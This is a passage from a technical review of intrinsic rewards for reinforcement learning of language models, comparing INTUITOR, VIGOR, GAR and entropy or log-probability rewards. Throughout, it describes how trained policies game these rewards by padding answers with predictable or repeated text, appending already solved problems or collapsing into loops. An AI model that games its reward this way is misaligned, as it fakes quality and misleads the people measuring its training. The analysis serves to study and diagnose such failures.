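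It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the reward. Li and colleagues recommend a variant that weights each completion by its probability plus a constant, such as 0.1. A completion with a log-probability of −100 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which is negligible beside 0.1, so nearly every long completion would get the same weight regardless of the model's confidence in it. Their printed algorithm also computes probabilities at the sampling temperature, in which case equal weighting should have no effect on average, because it raises each completion's probability in proportion to how often the model already produces it.

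### Five rewards on one model

He et al. compared five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base: majority voting, self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability and whole-sequence probability. They trained on DAPO-17k, which has about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested on three sets of competition problems, sampling 32 solutions per problem. They tuned the training settings separately for each reward.

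| Reward | How it combines scores | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Compares final answers only | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |
| Self-certainty | Average | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass through the data |
| Token entropy | Average | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | Average | Repetitive text |
| Whole-sequence probability | Product | Very short answers |

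Rewarding whole-sequence probability favors short answers, as expected, because each added token multiplies the probability by at most 1. He et al. suggest that using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or the average log-probability, would probably reduce this bias. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability, so both rank completions in the same order as a reward that led to repetition in the same experiment. Dividing the total log-probability by length removes the incentive for brevity but lets predictable filler raise the reward.

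They attribute the repetition to high-probability repeated tokens, which lower an average. That fits the two entropy rewards but can't fully explain the repetition, because self-certainty is also an average. He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty is less aggressive because it compares each distribution with a uniform one. The four-token example suggests a more specific reason. A token can be nearly certain and still have modest self-certainty if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary, so predictable filler may raise self-certainty less reliably than it lowers entropy. No one in these studies has tested this by measuring the self-certainty of filler.

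The comparison used only one small model and one dataset. Tuning each reward separately shows each near its best but makes it harder to attribute the differences to the formulas alone. In other experiments, by contrast, responses became shorter under averaged rewards. All four rewards that produced the short-response collapse in Jin and colleagues' code experiments were averages. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and two Qwen3 models on mathematics with averaged self-certainty, entropy and log-probability. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, and completions suddenly became drastically shorter with some combinations of model and reward.

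### INTUITOR and the claim that self-certainty resists length bias

In their main experiments with INTUITOR, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. Training lasted 58 steps of 128 problems each, about one pass through the data. They limited completions to 3,072 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent for the larger model.

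| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO with correct answers | INTUITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |

INTUITOR came close to GRPO on mathematics without seeing any answers, and it was ahead after the first ten steps. It also did better on code, though neither model had trained on it. Part of that advantage may come from following instructions better. In examples from Zhao and colleagues, the GRPO model sometimes returns the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" instead of a program, and the INTUITOR model does the same until about step 20. The gain on LiveCodeBench also depended on the KL penalty. Without it, INTUITOR scored 8.1%, below the untrained model.

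It is unclear exactly which settings were used, because the main text gives a KL penalty of 0.005 and implies a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, while the appendix lists 0.0005 and $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Such differences can matter for this method. With the 7-billion-parameter model, performance rose briefly and then fell at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, but was stable at $1 \times 10^{-6}$.

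Zhao and colleagues say self-certainty is reportedly less prone than perplexity or entropy to favour long text, citing earlier work in which three of them used it to choose the best of several finished answers. Training, unlike choosing among finished answers, changes how the model writes, and it can exploit a bias too weak to affect a selection. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so adding high-scoring text raises it whether or not that text is useful. For example, if the first 200 tokens average 24 and the next 200 average 34, the overall average rises to 29.

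Their evidence that the choice of reward matters comes partly from two runs with log-probability. With summed log-probability on the 3-billion-parameter model, completions quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell sharply. (They write that the reward also fell, but shorter completions should raise this reward, so they probably mean accuracy, as in the figure caption.) With averaged log-probability on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, completions became too long and training destabilised. These results match the predictions for a sum and an average, but the runs also used different models. The smaller model already produced a lot of repetitive text before training, so the formula may not fully explain why completions shrank in one run and grew in the other.

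In a cleaner comparison, the 3-billion-parameter model was trained for two passes through the data, with self-certainty as the reward in one run (INTUITOR) and averaged entropy in the other. Both runs reached similar peak accuracy, but INTUITOR stayed near its peak while the entropy run declined steadily and tended toward longer completions. On the smaller model, entropy training soon reduced the output to a single repeated character. Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where RENT, which uses entropy, averaged 57.7% over five benchmarks and INTUITOR 55.5%. Most of that gap comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Both results can be right if entropy training reaches at least as high a peak but loses its gains sooner.

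Self-certainty may still have a length bias. INTUITOR produced significantly longer completions than GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter model and generally longer ones on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where accuracy gains in training were similar. In Wen and colleagues' runs, its completions were also much longer than VIGOR's. Zhao and colleagues interpret the growth as more detailed reasoning that makes the model more confident in its final answer. But the final answer is a small part of the average, so greater confidence in it can hardly raise the reward unless the added reasoning is itself predictable.

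The added text can contribute little. In one printed example, where the task is to count passengers over 60, the INTUITOR model lists four steps before writing the same program as the GRPO model. The added reasoning may well help in other cases, judging by the LiveCodeBench scores.

Zhao and colleagues' first attempts with larger models provide the clearest evidence against the claim. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one. Training with self-certainty strengthened this tendency, and the run collapsed almost immediately. Training became stable only after they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more completions per problem. When they scored completions with a fixed copy of the base model instead of the current policy, the policy learned to append an already solved problem to its answer.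 In both failures, as in the 200-token example, the model pads its answer with text that has no bearing on the question but can raise the average.

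## How a gradient-norm reward depends on length

VIGOR scores a completion by the size of a gradient instead of the model's confidence, but it also starts by averaging over tokens. Wen and colleagues found that this average favours long completions, so they multiply by the square root of the length to compensate. The correction works well for ordinary text but is less likely to work for text that the model predicts easily, which makes up most padding.

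### From a completion to a reward

For each prompt, VIGOR samples a group of completions, eight in the published runs. It runs each completion back through the model and computes its loss:

$$\ell(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A backward pass gives the gradient $g(y) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(y)$, a vector with one entry for each parameter of the model. Training would normally use this vector to change the parameters. VIGOR leaves them alone at this stage and computes only the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is

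$$S(y) = -\sqrt{T}\,\lVert g(y)\rVert_2$$

The minus sign gives completions with small gradients the higher scores.

VIGOR then discards everything about the scores except their order. In a group of $G$ completions, the worst gets rank 0 and the best gets rank $G-1$, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{2 \cdot \text{rank}}{G-1} - 1$$

This spaces the rewards evenly from −1 to +1. When GRPO converts them to advantages, a group of eight completions always gets about ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. Even if all eight norms are nearly identical, the best completion gets +1.53 and the worst gets −1.53. A slight bias toward long completions can therefore have a large effect if it decides the order.

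The GRPO update treats the gradient norm as a fixed number, as it does the confidence rewards, so training cannot shrink the gradients directly. It can, however, make completions with small gradients more likely.

The method needs a separate backward pass for each completion. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a training step took 3.26 minutes, compared with 2.34 for a correctness reward and 3.60 for INTUITOR. Computing the gradient only for the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores, reduced the time to 2.53 minutes.

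### The case for small gradients

The gradient of a loss is zero at its minimum, so Wen and colleagues take a small gradient norm as a sign that the parameters are near a point where the completion's loss stops changing, and that training on the completion would change the model less. They picture valid answers in flat regions of the loss and invalid answers in steep ones.

There is a problem with this reasoning. When the policy samples its own text, the gradients of the log-probability average to zero whatever the parameters are:

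$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

This follows because the probabilities of all completions must add up to 1. It holds for any policy, good or bad, so a gradient close to zero in this sense doesn't indicate how good the policy is. The norm for a single completion depends on how uncertain the model was about the tokens it sampled.

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *In Good GRACEs*, where they tried to predict which of 15 language models would write the best training solutions for a smaller student model. They too interpreted small gradients as a sign that the teacher's text fit the student well. Yet the largest gradients came from text the student had written itself, which should fit it best. That text was also nearly useless for training, and a student trained on it reached only 4% accuracy. So a large norm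 can be a sign of disordered or random text, even if the explanation in terms of fit is wrong.

VIGOR's ranking does contain information about correctness. Wen and colleagues checked it at two early points in training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH problems:

| Position in the group | Correct at step 10 (%) | Correct at step 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest corrected norm) | 70.5 | 72.3 |
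| 2 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 67.9 | 69.8 |
| 4 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| 5 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| 6 | 60.7 | 66.0 |
| 7 | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| 8 (largest corrected norm) | 52.7 | 63.4 |

At step 10, accuracy varied by at most 4.4 points across the top five positions and dropped sharply only in the bottom three. The score therefore separated bad completions from decent ones better than it ranked the decent ones. By step 20, much of the drop at the bottom had disappeared, and the best-ranked completions' lead over the group average had shrunk from 7.0 points at step 10 to 4.5.

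Wen and colleagues consider this narrowing normal for a model close to convergence. But about a third of the completions were still wrong at step 20, so many errors remained to detect. Perhaps the easily detected failures, such as garbled text, had become rarer, leaving fluently written mistakes.

### Why averaging favours long completions

The gradient of an averaged loss is the average of the gradients at each token:

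$$g(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

These token gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk. The sum of $T$ steps of size $\sigma$ in unrelated directions typically has length about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $T$ to get the average leaves $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$, so a completion four times as long has about half the gradient norm, even if its reasoning is no better. Without a correction, VIGOR would give the longer completion a higher reward.

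The $1/\sqrt{T}$ rule has a stronger basis than Wen and colleagues claim. They offer it only as a loose analogy because the tokens of a text are not independent, but the rule only requires the token gradients to be uncorrelated, and sampling ensures this. Whatever the text so far, the expected gradient of the next token's log-probability is zero, so on average the new gradient neither reinforces nor opposes the sum of the earlier ones. The result is exact when the length is fixed and the program samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. It is an approximation for Wen and colleagues because they sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which sharpens the probabilities a little, and their completions varied in length.

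It is a close one. They sorted their training completions by length and averaged the norms:

| Average tokens | Raw norm | Norm multiplied by √T |
|---|---|---|
| about 250 | about 180 | about 2,850 |
| about 500 | about 130 | about 2,910 |
| about 750 | about 105 | about 2,880 |
| about 1,000 | about 90 | about 2,840 |

The raw norm halves between 250 and 1,000 tokens, while the corrected norm hardly changes.

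These averages pool completions of different prompts, but VIGOR only compares completions of the same prompt. Hard problems tend to produce longer solutions with more uncertain tokens, which have larger gradients. This difference between prompts could hide an advantage that longer completions still have among completions of the same prompt. Computing the correlation between length and corrected norm separately for each prompt would show whether that advantage exists. The last row is also very close to the 1,024-token limit, so it probably includes many truncated completions.

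Researchers had already seen the same length effect when selecting training data. *LESS* (2024) describes a method that selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. With unnormalised gradients, the method strongly favoured short examples, because they had larger gradients. For one set of reasoning tasks, the chosen examples averaged 19 tokens, and the model trained on them scored 37.4%. After normalisation, the chosen examples averaged 101 tokens and the score was 41.5%. VIGOR favours small gradients rather than large ones, so the same effect biases it towards long outputs.

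In an appendix, *LESS* considers a model in which each token gradient is a shared direction, perhaps set by the topic, plus independent noise. Averaging removes the noise but not the shared part, so the norm falls toward a floor instead of zero. According to the paper, the noise is probably not independent, because tokens in the same text are related in meaning.

Panigrahi and colleagues measured a much slower decline, roughly $1/\log T$, under which the norm falls by only a fifth between 250 and 1,000 tokens. A component shared across the token gradients might explain this, because they computed their student models' gradients on text from other models, where token gradients need not average to zero. Multiplying by $\sqrt{T}$ would then overcorrect and penalise length, since the score at 1,000 tokens would be 1.6 times the score at 250. The square root suits text that the policy has just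 sampled, but there is no reason to expect it to suit reference solutions or text from an older version of the model.

### Training without the correction

Wen and colleagues also trained both of their models without the factor $\sqrt{T}$. Completions kept getting longer, and the smaller model's accuracy collapsed. The table gives accuracy in percent. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems, and the averages cover three mathematics tests and two code tests.

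| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | Mathematics average | Code average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 67.93 | 54.80 | 22.28 | 48.34 | 16.98 |
| 3B, VIGOR | 81.80 | 64.60 | 31.02 | 59.14 | 27.95 |
| 3B, without √T | 0.08 | 60.40 | 1.66 | 20.71 | 0.00 |
| 7B, before training | 43.06 | 63.00 | 21.68 | 42.58 | 9.69 |
| 7B, VIGOR | 88.70 | 76.20 | 44.42 | 69.77 | 40.42 |
| 7B, without √T | 87.87 | 75.00 | 42.01 | 68.29 | 41.34 |

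After training, the 3B model answered only one of GSM8K's 1,319 school problems correctly (0.08%), yet it solved 60.4% of the harder MATH500 problems, more than before training. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, barely changed, from 36.9% to 36.4%. The paper does not explain this discrepancy.

The near-zero scores may exaggerate how much reasoning ability the model lost, since a model that can do competition mathematics has presumably not forgotten arithmetic. Each benchmark has its own evaluation script, and some may handle text after the answer better than others. For example, a script that reads the last number in the text would fail if the model moved on to something else. The run would still be a failure, because the model can't stop.

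Without the correction, the 7B model's mathematics average fell by only 1.5 points, and its code average rose slightly. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because larger models give a less noisy signal. A simpler possible explanation is that the 7B model had less opportunity to exploit the bias during training. The 3B run made 156 updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the 7B run made 66 updates at half that rate.

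They tested the ranking step in the same way. Using the scores directly instead of ranking them lowered mathematics scores only slightly, but the 7B model's MMLU-Pro score dropped from 43.1% to 34.2%. They attribute this to large differences in scale between prompts and occasional extreme values. GRPO already divides by each group's standard deviation, which removes the differences between prompts, so extreme values within a group are the more plausible cause. As with whole-sequence probability, one extreme value would leave the other seven completions with nearly equal advantages, which ranking prevents.

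### VIGOR and INTUITOR over a longer run

Wen and colleagues plot 198 training steps of the 7B model under INTUITOR, VIGOR and a correctness reward. All three raised accuracy quickly at first. Under INTUITOR, accuracy later drifted down while completions became much longer. VIGOR kept its accuracy and produced substantially shorter completions than INTUITOR, though not as short as those under the correctness reward. Trigram repetition rates were similar under the two intrinsic rewards and higher than under the correctness reward.

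The two completions that INTUITOR ranked highest in each group also became less accurate late in the run. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that INTUITOR's reward no longer tracked correctness, but accuracy was falling across the whole group, which could explain the drop by itself.

INTUITOR's completions were limited to 1,024 tokens, so it is unclear how long they would have become. Truncated answers may account for some of the lost accuracy, but the paper does not plot the truncation rate, so readers cannot distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

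The length of the run is unclear too. The settings list 66 steps for the 7B model, not 198. Judging by the batch sizes, 66 steps is about one pass through the 7,500 training problems, so 198 would be three passes. If the benchmark scores come from the 66-step models, they were measured at an earlier stage of training than the end of the curves, where INTUITOR had deteriorated.

VIGOR's advantage over INTUITOR on those benchmarks could come from the ranking step instead of the gradient. To test this, Wen and colleagues added the same ranking to INTUITOR:

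| Test (7B model) | INTUITOR | INTUITOR with ranking | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.19 | 88.93 | 88.70 |
| MATH500 | 76.20 | 74.60 | 76.20 |
| AMC | 35.99 | 40.36 | 44.42 |
| Average | 66.46 | 67.96 | 69.77 |

Ranking closed 1.5 points of the 3.3-point gap. About three-quarters of the remaining difference comes from AMC, where four percentage points equal between three and four problems. Wen and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm is the main source of the improvement. The gradient norm may well help, but the evidence is weak because the paper reports one score per method and no variation between training runs.

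After training on programming problems, the 3B model averaged 23.6% on the code tests with VIGOR and 25.4% with INTUITOR. The same training gave VIGOR the higher mathematics score, 56.6% compared with 52.1%. The researchers suggest that success in competitive programming often depends on choosing the right algorithm, and that the gradient norm may not reflect that choice well.

### Predictable text still lowers the corrected norm

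The $\sqrt{T}$ correction assumes that the added tokens have gradients about as large as the rest. If a completion of 250 ordinary tokens gains 750 tokens with gradients close to zero, the sum of the gradients stays about the same while the length quadruples, so the raw norm falls to about a quarter. The factor $\sqrt{T}$ only doubles, so the corrected norm still falls by about half.

| Completion | Raw norm | Norm multiplied by √T |
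|---|---|---|
| 250 ordinary tokens | 180 | 2,850 |
| 1,000 ordinary tokens | 90 | 2,850 |
| 250 ordinary tokens and 750 with near-zero gradients | 45 | 1,420 |

The padded completion would easily win against the other two. Wen and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from the same cancellation that justifies their correction. When the token gradients are uncorrelated,

$$\sqrt{T}\,\lVert g(y)\rVert_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert g_t\rVert_2^2}$$

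The right-hand side is the root-mean-square size of the token gradients, which is a kind of average, so it has the same weakness as average entropy. Adding tokens with below-average values improves the corrected score, even if those values aren't close to zero. For example, if the 750 extra tokens have gradients half as large as the others, the corrected norm falls by about a third.

No other power of $T$ would solve the problem, because a factor that depends only on length is the same for padding and ordinary text. Multiplying by $T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$ would remove the benefit of zero-gradient padding, but it would also make the score of ordinary text worse as the text got longer.

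Removing tokens can also improve a completion's score. Because the average uses squared gradient sizes, a few uncertain tokens can dominate it. If 40 tokens in a 200-token completion have gradients ten times as large as the rest, removing those 40 cuts the corrected norm by 78%, while doubling the completion's length with zero-gradient padding would cut it by only 29%. VIGOR's score can therefore favour either longer or shorter text, as the averaged confidence rewards can.

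Whether padding has small gradients depends on how predictable it is. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the norm of a token's gradient with respect to any layer's activations lies between two multiples of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token. At the model's output, where the bounds are tightest, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a gradient norm between 0.5 and 0.71, while a token with a probability of 0.999 has one between 0.001 and 0.0014. Farther from the output, the bounds can be very loose because they multiply together a constant for each layer. But when Yang and colleagues measured gradient norms over all the parameters of a 7B model during GRPO training, the norms were still roughly proportional to $1 - p$. A nearly certain token therefore adds one to $T$ and almost nothing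 to the gradient, and repeated text can contain many such tokens.

Gradient size also tracks entropy. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared the two for each token in mathematics and code solutions from models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and found a nearly straight-line relationship on logarithmic scales. Most tokens had a probability near 1. The paper also proved that, as the probability approaches 1, the ratio of the two logarithms approaches 1 if the gradient is taken at the model's output. The two measures differ for unlikely tokens, which have large gradients even where entropy is low. Even so, VIGOR's corrected reward probably has a lot in common with a confidence reward averaged over tokens.

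Wen and colleagues see a bigger difference. They suggest that VIGOR is more stable because its reward draws on a huge number of parameters, whereas a reward computed from next-token probabilities is easier to exploit through superficial changes to the text. Their lower-compute variant is evidence against this explanation. It uses only the gradient of the output layer, which depends only on the next-token probabilities, the chosen tokens and the model's final internal states. It averaged 69.5% on the mathematics tests, almost the same as the full version's 69.8%.

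It is unclear from the curves whether VIGOR's policy had begun to pad. Its completions were longer and more repetitive than those of the policy trained with the correctness reward, as expected from the padding argument, but they stayed much shorter than INTUITOR's. The reward can make predictable padding more common only after the policy samples some. The run may have been too short for this to happen, or the KL penalty of 0.01 may have prevented it. A direct test, which requires no training, would be to append restatements or repeated lines to finished completions and measure how often their rank improves.

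### Comparing gradient directions

A reward that uses only the gradient's direction avoids the problem of zero-gradient padding. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, use this direction to compare a model's solution with an expert's. Their method, Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), multiplies each token's gradient at the model's output layer by the model's internal state at that position, averages the results over the solution, and rescales the average to a norm of 1. It does the same for an expert's solution to the same problem. The alignment score $b(y)$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

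Unlike VIGOR, GAR keeps the correctness reward. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, a wrong answer earns zero and a correct one earns

$$r = 1 + 0.5\,\max\big(0,\; b(y) - \bar{b}\big)$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the average alignment of the correct completions in the group. The gradient only helps to choose among answers that have already passed the check.

In the example with 750 zero-gradient tokens, the average vector shrinks but keeps its direction, so the cosine doesn't change and padding a correct solution this way would neither help nor hurt. The score also uses at most 768 tokens of a completion, which limits the influence of very long ones. It may still depend somewhat on length. If each token gradient is a shared direction plus noise, as in the model *LESS* describes, a longer text averages out more of the noise and could align better with the expert's solution for that reason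 alone.

Zheng and colleagues argue that alignment reflects the method of solution rather than surface features such as length. On six problems, correct completions that used the expert's method had an average cosine of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for those that used another valid method. This is some evidence for their claim, but they did not compare completions of equal length. The result also means that the bonus discourages good solutions that differ from the expert's.

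Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters for 400 steps, repeating each configuration ten times. With their method, the 8B model solved 9.2% of AIME 2026 problems in a single attempt, compared with 8.0% when trained with GRPO and the correctness reward alone. The method also improved on GRPO on three other sets of competition problems. But when they removed the correctness reward and trained on alignment alone, accuracy fell well below that of ordinary GRPO, even though the model was still learning from a comparison with expert solutions.

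## Why repeated text earns a high reward

Padding improves an averaged confidence reward or VIGOR's corrected gradient norm only if the model can predict the added text easily. Text that the completion already contains is often the easiest to predict, because each copy of a phrase makes another copy more likely. Researchers measured this effect years before anyone trained a model on its own confidence.

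### How a phrase makes its own repetition likely

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that a language model gives a repeated phrase a higher probability after each repetition. This happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, short or long, including randomly sampled ones. They also generated passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) and counted how many ended in at least three copies of the same phrase. The table converts their perplexities into average log-probabilities, which some confidence rewards use.

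| Text | Average log-probability | Ending in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | −2.52 | 0.28 |
| Most probable token at every step (greedy decoding) | −0.41 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, which looks for a probable whole text | −0.39 | 28.94 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | −2.33 | 0.66 |
| Sampling from the unmodified probabilities | −3.12 | 0.22 |

A reward for average log-probability would rank the greedily decoded text far above human writing. Loops only partly explain this, because greedy decoding picks probable tokens whether or not they repeat earlier text. Beam search reached the same log-probability with fewer than half as many loops as greedy decoding.

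In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of repetition. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of randomly drawn tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times and recorded the probability that a 750-million-parameter model gave to every token. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies almost always raised the average probability until it reached a ceiling. The probability rose faster and reached a higher ceiling for sentences that were more probable to begin with, so a model's own fluent sentences are especially easy for it to repeat.

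Larger models show the same effect. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating a sentence ten times significantly raised its probability in every model tested, including one with 30 billion parameters.

Random sampling usually breaks a loop early. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the model completes another exact copy only 12% of the time. At 0.99 per token it does so 82% of the time, and at 0.999, 98%. A loop therefore tends either to end after a copy or two or to last a long time.

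Training can also reverse the effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that lowered the probability of each further copy. After that, the probability of a repeated sentence fell with each added copy. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate 4-grams dropped from 44.2% to 22.0%, still above the 1.1% in human text.

### Where the copying comes from

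One explanation is the training data. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and repetition in output in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. When they blocked some of the model's attention to repeated words during training, the model looped much less. But the model can't simply be imitating loops it has read, because Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02% of sentences in their training corpus repeated the previous sentence. Names and set phrases recur far more often, and learning to copy them is useful.

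Another explanation involves the trained network's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes loops as cases in which these heads dominate the output, helped by individual neurons that detect and amplify repetition. The same heads let a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, so removing them could damage this ability. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) set out to measure that trade-off.

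The two explanations are compatible, because training data shapes the network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, found that data is not the only factor. He started 17 models from random pairs of tokens and always took the most probable next token given only the last two. Pythia and GPT-Neo models learned from the same corpus, and most of them arrived at the newline token more often than at any other. The Pythia models often kept producing newlines, while the GPT-Neo models almost always moved on to other tokens. A nine-token prompt can change such results, so they may not hold for long mathematical solutions.

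*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that loops in reasoning models generally begin when the model gets stuck, and that its reasoning repeats before its wording does. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews research reporting that smaller models in particular fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what comes next. Confidence should be low when the model gets stuck, as the designers of a confidence reward intended, but the loop that follows soon raises the average confidence again, and the reward with it.

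### From a probable token to a high reward

At its output layer, a model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model samples token $y$, the loss at that position is $-\log p(y)$, and its derivative with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p(y))}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

The derivative is $p(y) - 1$ for the sampled token and $p(v)$ for every other token $v$. Training passes these values back through the network as the error signal. They all approach zero as $p(y)$ approaches 1, so nearly certain tokens have small gradients.

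The confidence scores improve at the same time. The table shows this for the simplest case, where one other token has all the remaining probability.

| Probability of the repeated token | Log-probability | Entropy (nats) | Gap between the top two | Size of error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.325 | 0.8 | 0.141 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.056 | 0.98 | 0.014 |
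| 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.001 |

The values in every column move in the direction that their reward favours, whether or not the token adds anything to the solution. A confidence reward and a gradient reward can therefore both be high for a loop that contributes nothing.

To see how a loop changes the average, suppose a model writes a 300-token solution with an average loss of 0.5 nats per token, then repeats a 20-token sentence. The sentence also averages 0.5 nats per token the first time, when it is new text, then 0.1 the second time and 0.01 in later copies.

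| Copies of the sentence | Total tokens | Total loss (nats) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 150.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 320 | 160.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 340 | 162.0 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 500 | 163.6 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 1,300 | 171.6 | 0.13 |

The first copy of the solution does not lower the average loss, and two copies lower it very little. Fifty copies cut it by almost three-quarters, although the solution is the same.

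Self-certainty does not necessarily rise when a model repeats text in a loop. With a vocabulary of 150,000, predicting one token with probability 0.999 gives a self-certainty of only 6.9 if the other tokens share the remaining probability equally, compared with about 24 for ordinary text in Jin and colleagues' runs. Real distributions are never that even, so a loop may still raise self-certainty.

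### A model that repeats one character

Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to minimise average token entropy. After a few updates, the model produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. This is close to the best possible score. If only the first character carries any uncertainty, say 2 nats, then a completion of 3,072 characters averages 0.0007 nats per token. (The printed reward formula has one minus sign too many and would favour high entropy, but the description and the result both fit a reward for low entropy.)

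They ran the experiment because they expected a collapse. Looping text often has low entropy, and with chat-style prompts this base model already wrote repetitive nonsense and solved only 0.2% of GSM8K's problems. They argue that, without enough supervised training to steer it away from such text, a model can start repeating itself and never recover. That fits how GRPO works, since it has nothing better to reinforce once every completion in a group is a loop.

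The weak starting model is only part of the explanation, because the choice of confidence score also mattered. INTUITOR began from the same model and also averaged its reward over tokens, yet its completions became shorter and less garbled, and its GSM8K accuracy rose to 71.1%.

Even so, Zhao and colleagues report that noisy training data, such as incomplete questions, can push INTUITOR toward repetitive text. The model may become more confident when writing its own problem-like text than when answering a question it cannot solve. It usually recovered quickly once training resumed on cleaner data.

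### Repeated tokens under a teacher's score

The most detailed record of repetition spreading during training comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes completions and a stronger teacher model scores every token. The advantage of a token is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does.

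*Demystifying OPD* followed three student-teacher pairs on 13,000 mathematics problems. The students were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the teachers were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and OpenThinker3-7B. At first, accuracy improved, and although about half of the smaller student's completions and a quarter of the larger one's hit the token limit, hardly any were highly repetitive. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all completions were hitting the limit, the share of highly repetitive ones rose to 30–60%, and accuracy on MATH500 fell sharply.

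The jumps in length and measured repetition coincide partly because of how repetition is defined. A completion counts as highly repetitive only if its last 10,000 characters compress to less than a tenth of their size. Completions shorter than 10,000 characters can't qualify however much they loop, so some looping may have begun earlier.

Repetitive tokens had larger advantages than other tokens throughout training, but they were too rare at first to matter much. After the jump they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was 4 to 9 times that of the rest. The paper formalises the feedback by splitting the update into two parts:

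$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathbf{1}\{s \notin \mathcal{R}\}\,\Delta(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathbf{1}\{s \in \mathcal{R}\}\,\Delta(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of repetitive endings, and $\Delta(s)$ is the average update from the next token. The second part grows as the student loops more. If that part favours staying in the loop, the student loops even more.

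Repetitive tokens can quickly come to make up most of the total advantage as they fill more of the text. By a rough calculation, if they have 9 times the usual advantage but make up only 1% of the text, they account for about 8% of the total. At 30% of the text, they account for 79%, or 63% if their advantage is only 4 times the usual. These figures overstate the tokens' influence on the parameters, because each advantage multiplies a gradient that is close to zero when the student is nearly certain of the token.

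The split holds for any set of tokens, so the argument depends on the measured advantages. The reported ratio is hard to interpret. When a student samples from its own distribution, its expected advantage at any position equals minus its KL divergence from the teacher, so it is never positive. If both groups of tokens had negative averages, a ratio of 4 to 9 would mean that repetitive tokens scored worse.

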